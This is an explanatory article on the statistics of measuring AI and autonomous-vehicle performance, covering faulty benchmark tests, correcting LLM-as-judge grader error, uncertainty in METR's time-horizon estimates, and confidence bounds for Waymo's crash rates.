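With 500 problems, a score of 80.9% has a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points, but this does not account for faulty tests. If a model can write a correct fix for 90% of the problems, and the tests reject every correct fix for the 82 faulty ones, the model passes 376 of the 418 other problems. It scores 75.2%, with an interval from 71.4% to 79.0%, so the true value of 90% is 11 points above the top of the interval. Adding more problems with the same share of faults would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

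Leaked fixes, by contrast, raise scores. If the same model had memorised fixes that pass on 31 of the faulty problems, its score would rise to 81.4%. This is closer to 90% only because the two errors partly cancel. An equally skilled model that had not seen those fixes would score 6 points lower.

The 59.4% figure comes from an audit of problems that o3 failed, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct fixes make models fail, so problems with such tests are more common among the failures. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, and if one in ten of them were faulty, the share would be about 24%. The audit would also tend to miss tests too weak to catch a wrong fix, because they make a problem easier to pass.

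A later audit avoided some of this selection. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The agents identified overly weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% broken tasks and withdrew its recommendation. Even the higher count may be too low, because neither review covered the tasks the filter had not flagged.

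The best models had passed 587 tasks on this benchmark, or 80.3%. Only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers', so they cannot explain all of these passes. The other broken tasks that the model passed must have had overly strict tests or poor instructions, where a model has to guess the missing details or know them already.

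### Correcting for known grader error

Hidden tests cannot mark an essay or a conversation, so assessors often use another language model as the grader. Two numbers describe the errors of any grader that marks answers right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Software tests that are too narrow reduce sensitivity, and weak ones reduce specificity.

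Let θ be the true rate of right answers. The grader passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect.

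A grader that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. If 40 out of 100 answers are right, the grader passes 38 of those and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, giving a score of 50%. The correction recovers the true score: (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30/0.75 = 40%.

The same grader gives scores that are too high for models with a true rate below 80% and too low for models above it, so a model that is right 90% of the time would score 87.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the formula for this point, where the two kinds of mistake balance. The grader also shrinks differences between models by a quarter, so two models with true rates of 40% and 60% would score 50% and 65%.

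Real graders can be much more lenient than this one. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) found that a language model judging each answer once approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers.

### Uncertainty about the grader

Assessors rarely know a grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. They estimate both from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have also marked. Suppose that the grader marks n answers, and that the calibration set has m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones. Write p for the observed rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

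[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The first term is the ordinary sampling error. The other two come from doubt about the grader, and marking more answers automatically does nothing to reduce them. For the grader above, leaving out small-sample adjustments, the formula gives these intervals:

| Method | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw score on 1,000 answers | 50% ± 3.1 points |
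| Corrected, with the grader's rates known exactly | 40% ± 4.1 points |
| Corrected, with the rates estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong answers | 40% ± 7.8 points |
| The same, with unlimited automatic marking | 40% ± 6.7 points |
| 200 human marks on a random sample, with no automatic grader | 40% ± 6.8 points |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, and its interval is the only one that excludes the true score. The last row weakens the case for automatic grading, because 200 human marks alone do about as well as 200 human marks plus unlimited automatic ones. Using two wrong answers for every right one in the calibration set would help a little, cutting the ±7.8 to ±7.4.

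Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real graders. They tried seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, and none was accurate enough for this method to beat human marks alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, one was accurate enough. For six models on Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

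The correction becomes unreliable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero. If a grader passes 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, this value is 0.1, and a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected one. At exactly zero, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its marks contain no information about the true rate. The formula can also give impossible results, such as a true rate of about −7% when the observed rate is 15% with the grader from the worked example. This can happen by chance in a small test, but in a large one it means that the grader's error rates must have changed.

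A grader's error rates may well differ from one model to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, for which sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

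Fiedler recommends reporting this sum for each model, and its difference between models, with intervals. These checks would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, and the interval for the difference in grader quality included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

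### Combining a few human marks with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The automatic grader marks a large pool of answers, and people mark a small random sample from the same source. The average gap between human and automatic marks on the sample then corrects the average for the pool:

estimate = average automatic mark on the pool + average of (human mark − automatic mark) on the sample.

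A refined version starts from the human marks instead:

estimate = average human mark + λ × (average automatic mark on the pool − average automatic mark on the sample).

If the sample contains unusually good answers, its automatic marks will tend to be higher than the pool's, and the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the two kinds of mark agree. Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula. For a useless grader the best weight is zero, which leaves just the human average, so a bad grader wastes effort but does not ruin the estimate if there are enough human marks.

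Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had judged the assistant's behaviour risky in about 52.5% of the conversations, and a language model grader judged it risky in about 65.5%. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels and combined those 100 with the grader's verdicts on the other 468 conversations. Intervals from the grader alone failed to cover the true figure even at the 95% level. The combined intervals covered it about as often as they should, and at the 90% level they were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the 100 expert labels alone. Matching that width with expert labels alone would take 143 to 157 labels.

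The gain is modest because it depends on the square of the correlation, ρ, between human and automatic marks. With n human marks and N answers in total, the human marks are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

On R-Judge, ρ was about 0.59, which gives 140, close to what Merad and colleagues measured. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that the number of human marks needed falls by about ρ² × 100%, or 35% here. Halving the number would take a correlation of about 0.71. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found that large volumes of a lenient grader's marks could not replace even a modest amount of human marking.

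A larger test used machine translation, where human judges score each translation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared pairs of translation systems on six datasets, using 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 scored only by machine. With a grader based on a language model, 95% intervals calculated from machine scores alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined human and machine scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those based on human scores alone. However, in simulations with few human scores, the standard significance test based on the combined method gave too many false alarms. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human marks for each model or condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

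The human-marked answers must also resemble the pool. Suppose an assessor uses the grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and takes the human marks from an older model that was right 60% of the time. The grader would have given that model 65%, so the average gap is −5 points. If a new model has an observed score of 50%, the first formula adds this gap and gives 45%, but the true score is 40%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would still give 40%, provided the grader treated both models alike, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology comparison. Fresh human marks for each model are safer. Even these did not fully correct that comparison. Prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7.

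### Checking graders against people

Few researchers who study how confident a language model should be in its answers seem to check their graders. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on methods for estimating this confidence, published between 2020 and March 2026. These methods are judged by whether they give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so the answers must first be graded. An automated grader did this in 61 of the papers (91%), and researchers checked the grader against people in only 14 of those 61 (23%). The survey covers one archive of language-processing papers and may not represent AI testing in general.

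Researchers who check a grader usually report how closely it agrees with human raters, but high agreement does not guarantee that the results are right. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had given similar scores across the topics, and a panel of six language models scored the same essays. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the raters was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Yet the panel's raw scores differed between topics with a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the topics were really equal. The panel had been generous to essays on one topic and slightly harsh on another. Prediction-powered inference raised the p-value to 0.31, and over 300 repetitions with different essays in the human-marked sample, it led to a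 false finding only 3.7% of the time.

In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a grader has little random noise.

Agreement with human marks is also a poor guide to which grader to use. Ilia and Aziz had people mark four language models' short answers to 300 questions, then ranked seven confidence methods using those marks and using various automated graders. Under the least accurate graders, the method that ranked first by human marks often came fourth to sixth. The best method puts nearly all the right answers at the top, so most marking errors lower its score, while they barely lower the score of a method that is close to guessing. Even graders that matched the human marks about equally well produced noticeably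 different rankings, because they made their mistakes on different answers.

Those experiments used only 100 answers for each combination of model and question set, and usually one human marker. Ilia and Aziz still found this enough to tell good graders from bad ones. They advise checking a grader within the assessment that will use it, by comparing the final rankings or scores as well as the individual marks.

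## METR's time horizons and errors in the measuring scale

An assessment can depend on people for its scale as well as its marks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and reports an AI model's ability in the same units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

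The 12 hours in Opus 4.6's result refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people. The human time only indicates how difficult a task is, so an error in the human times changes the result even if every one of the model's attempts is scored accurately.

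METR plots the horizons against models' release dates, and the chart shows exponential growth. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart has influenced both investment in AI and calls to slow AI down.

### From human times to a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used the 228 software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR times hired professionals on the tasks, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

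Each AI model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t. The value h is the 50% time horizon, since p = 1/2 when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that maximise

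Σ w [ S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p) ],

where the sum runs over tasks and S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w is 1/√m for a task in a family of m similar tasks. A family of 16 thus counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between treating its members as independent and treating them as one.

The same curve gives an 80% time horizon. At p = 0.8 the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β = 4 and

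80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

An 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope, β. For Opus 4.6, figures in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR's Alexander Barry, imply that β is about 0.6. Because (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.10, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of h, which is 12 hours, or roughly 70 minutes. With the same h and a β of 1, it would be three hours.

### The bootstrap interval

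METR calculates its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks from each chosen family in the same way, then attempts from each chosen task. It then refits the curve to this resampled data set and repeats the procedure many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

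This interval, like one for generalized accuracy, treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. It often extends from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

The interval around a model's time horizon is too wide for judging a change that keeps the tasks the same. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. All five new horizons were within the old intervals, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better in the old software, perhaps because it gave them more suitable prompts.

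### Errors outside the interval

Barry estimated how far several choices and errors could move the results for recent models.

| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives | No |
| Including public tasks | 40% lower without them for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | Only as chance variation between tasks |
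| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower after correction, with 0% to 60% plausible | No |
| Regularization mistake, corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower after correction | No |

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises these unexpected failures heavily. The penalty is 6.9 units where the curve gave success a 99.9% probability, compared with 0.69 where it gave 50%. Minimising the total penalty therefore flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones.

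Barry demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Of the alternatives Barry tried, a logistic curve with one slope for all models best predicted results on families left out of the fit. This curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

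The regularization mistake had also flattened the curves. Regularization penalises large parameter values to stop a fit from following noise. METR's calculation penalised β², which made the slopes shallower than the data supported. Every bootstrap sample went through the same calculation, so the intervals did not reflect the mistake.

About 15% of the suite is public, so those tasks may have leaked into models' training data. Leaving them out reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench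 ones. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, it is random error, which the bootstrap covers, but the bootstrap would not cover the systematic error that leakage would cause.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Because of this noise, the longest recorded times tend to be too long, so a model that solves those tasks gets credit for harder work than it did.

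To estimate the size of this bias, Barry added more noise by multiplying the human times by random factors, which raised the horizon. Extrapolating the trend back to zero noise gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, a reduction of 36%. This extrapolation is very uncertain, since doubling the noise raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. A cruder check, capping every human time at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

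Barry concludes that the results generally stay within the published intervals under reasonable choices. But the errors for recent models are mostly in the same direction, and they can add up. Leaving out public tasks and applying the noise correction puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly at the lower end of its interval.

### The top of the scale

METR's intervals became much wider as models approached the limit of its tasks.

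| AI model | 50% time horizon in hours | 95% interval in hours |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |

The first three rows are METR's estimates from January 2026, before it corrected the regularization mistake.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that it was difficult to set an upper limit for Opus 4.6 because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the fitted curve still gives a 37% chance of success at 30 hours, the length of the longest task. Some bootstrap samples happen to contain more of the long tasks that the model solved, and the curve fitted to those samples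 falls so slowly that it crosses 50% well beyond 30 hours. The upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation to more than twice the length of the longest task.

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model reliably solved three of the five and failed the others, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 23% to 88%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% interval for that model's result extends down to 8.5 hours, so the "at least" in the result is not a 95% lower limit.

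Long tasks also have the least reliable human completion times. METR had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cautions against taking the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because there are too few long tasks and their times involve guesswork.

Adding more long tasks helps reduce the uncertainty in time horizon estimates. In January, METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

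### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 models with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate people's abilities and questions' difficulties together. Their approach resembles the mixed model for GPQA Diamond, but it also uses the human times. In the fuller of their two versions, the log-odds that AI model j completes task i are

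α_j − βθ_i, where θ_i = f(log₂ T_i) + family effect + task effect.

Here α_j is the model's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty for AI, and T_i is its human time. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method requires f to be a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve that never decreases.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so on average a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

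Nguyen and Fithian also accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have similar outcomes. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so running a model eight times on one task gives much less information than running it once on each of eight unrelated tasks.

To test their predictions, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They compared their two versions with the single-slope logistic curve that had done best in Barry's test. Both versions did better on all 12 measures of prediction error, although the differences for most individual models were within the noise. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95%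 intervals. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so this correction mainly changes the horizons of earlier models.

After rescaling, the abilities α_j from their fuller version match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected time horizons do. Ability depends on performance across the whole suite, and only a small part of the suite falls in the flat region. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at these tasks very well while some of its horizons are wrong as measures of task length. This isn't guaranteed to last, because the relationship between task length and difficulty could be flat or steep for tasks longer than 30 hours.

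Analysts disagree more sharply about how 80% horizons are affected by variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. A commenter on the post agreed with the principle but had built a model that gave recent systems 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. They suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the experts' time estimates for differences in difficulty. While analysts of the same data disagree this much, an 80% horizon seems a poor basis for deciding what work to give a model.

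None of these methods removes the uncertainty in the recorded human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. This made the intervals for individual horizons only 14% wider, because the choice of tasks already contributes so much uncertainty. A systematic error would have a larger effect, shifting the horizons by a factor of 2.3 if every recorded time were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between one person and another.

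Such an error is plausible because the measured length of a task depends on which people METR times. Kwa (2026) writes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR hires. Someone who already knew the project would also be faster.

METR's treatment of failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR leaves them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but an unsuccessful six-hour attempt can be evidence that a task takes more than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, enough to offset most or all of a 30% reduction for noise.

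### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR released a new version of its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the results, with robustness checks and an appendix on estimating difficulty. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

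The longer tasks extend the top of the scale, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Independent errors in these estimates would partly average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate the time needed for week-long projects would inflate the horizons of all the strongest models.

Replacing the estimates with measurements is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

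The judgement tasks test whether the horizons apply to work that a program cannot mark. In one, AI models designed new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closer than any model had a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are too few to show how fast models are improving at them.

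Results on real work suggest a similar gap. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal also reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate 80% horizons on real tasks, which came to about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Given the dispute over METR's 80% horizons, some of that difference may come from the curve rather than the tasks.

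### Single values, comparisons and the trend

With intervals this wide, a sceptic can argue that the chart reveals little. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post by the LessWrong user shash42, pointed out that the best models' horizons that year lay between one and four hours, a range that included only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public and included cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on them, perhaps without meaning to. METR's staff accept much of this. David Rein of METR wrote about Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

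Kwa argues in defence that the errors in different models' horizons are correlated. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower all their horizons but have less effect on the ratios between them. The same reasoning supports paired comparisons of benchmark scores. METR's published intervals do not reflect this correlation, because the bootstrap draws tasks separately for each model. An interval for the ratio of two models' horizons would reflect it if each bootstrap sample used the same tasks for both models.

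The benefit of using shared tasks may be small for models close together on the chart. Kwa describes the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead. The benefit also depends on the models having similar strengths. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but changed most other models' by only 5% to 10%, so shared tasks did little to make comparisons with Opus 4.6 more reliable.

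Larger differences between models are much more certain. METR's interval for the original GPT-4, from March 2023, ends at 6.9 minutes, and its interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5.3 hours. Even from the top of the first interval to the bottom of the second, the horizon increased 46-fold in about three years. Recording every human time as twice its true value would double both horizons and leave this ratio unchanged. For the same reason, ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though the horizons changed far more.

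The exact rate of growth is less certain. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

An error in human times that grows with task length would also distort the rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had assigned its stronger professionals to the harder tasks. The longest tasks in the suite are about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 17 doublings. An error that gradually grew to a factor of 2 over that range would add or remove one doubling. The range from one hour to eight hours contains only three doublings, so an error that grew to a factor of 2 over it would change the count to two or four. Most of the longest tasks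 have estimated rather than measured human times, and Kwa relays a warning from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that errors in these estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

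## Waymo's safety record and the statistics of rare failures

METR has trouble measuring the strongest models because they fail too few of its tasks. The same problem is more extreme for people who assess driverless cars, because a car can drive millions of miles without seriously hurting anyone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes crash data detailed enough to show what statistics can and can't establish when failures are so rare.

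### Bounds from few or no failures

Suppose that a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 1.49% and the rule of three gives 1.5%.

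The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to k failures in n trials. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) p_U^i (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = 0.025, summing i from 0 to k

Σ C(n, i) p_L^i (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = 0.025, summing i from k to n.

For three failures in 200 trials, this gives an interval from 0.31% to 4.32%.

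Driving doesn't divide naturally into trials, so analysts usually count crashes over a distance and model the count with a Poisson distribution. If μ is the expected number of crashes, the chance of exactly i crashes is e^(−μ) μ^i / i!. The limits for μ come from the same two conditions, and dividing those limits by the distance gives limits for the crash rate.

| Failures observed | One-sided 95% upper bound on the expected number | Two-sided 95% interval |
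|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.62 to 8.77 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 4.80 to 18.39 |

### RAND's 275 million miles

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

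One death raises the requirement to 4.74/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 435 million miles. A company that kept driving after a death until it reached the higher figure would get a second chance to pass. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles with no deaths. It has a further 2.6% chance of having one death by then and none in the next 160 million miles, which raises the risk of a false pass to 7.6%. The decision rule therefore has to state beforehand what happens after a death.

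Even a fleet with half the human death rate would fail the test 78% of the time, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing it.

Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and a fleet would need only 173 million miles without a death to show that it matched the drivers of 1994. Injuries are much easier to study. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matched human drivers.

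### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. These figures cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

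Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes per mile because it knows only its own cars' mileage. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make Waymo's relative crash rate look almost twice as high as it is.

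The company then adjusts the human crash rate in two ways. It gives more weight to the rate in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the rate of injury crashes to account for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.

Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions, and the intervals come from the exact Poisson limits for Waymo's counts.

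| Severity of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals treat the human rate as exact. Waymo's method allows for chance in both counts by applying the Clopper–Pearson interval to Waymo's share of the combined crashes, but this makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only three events.

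The intervals have narrowed as Waymo's cars have driven more miles. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reported on a study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, which estimated a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%. By June 2026 there had been 15 such crashes, against an expected 404. The estimate is still 96%, but the interval now runs from about 94% to 98%.

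### What the data can say about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09. Any of the three crashes in Waymo's most severe category could have been fatal. One death would raise the bound to 1.75, and three to 2.86. The comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads.

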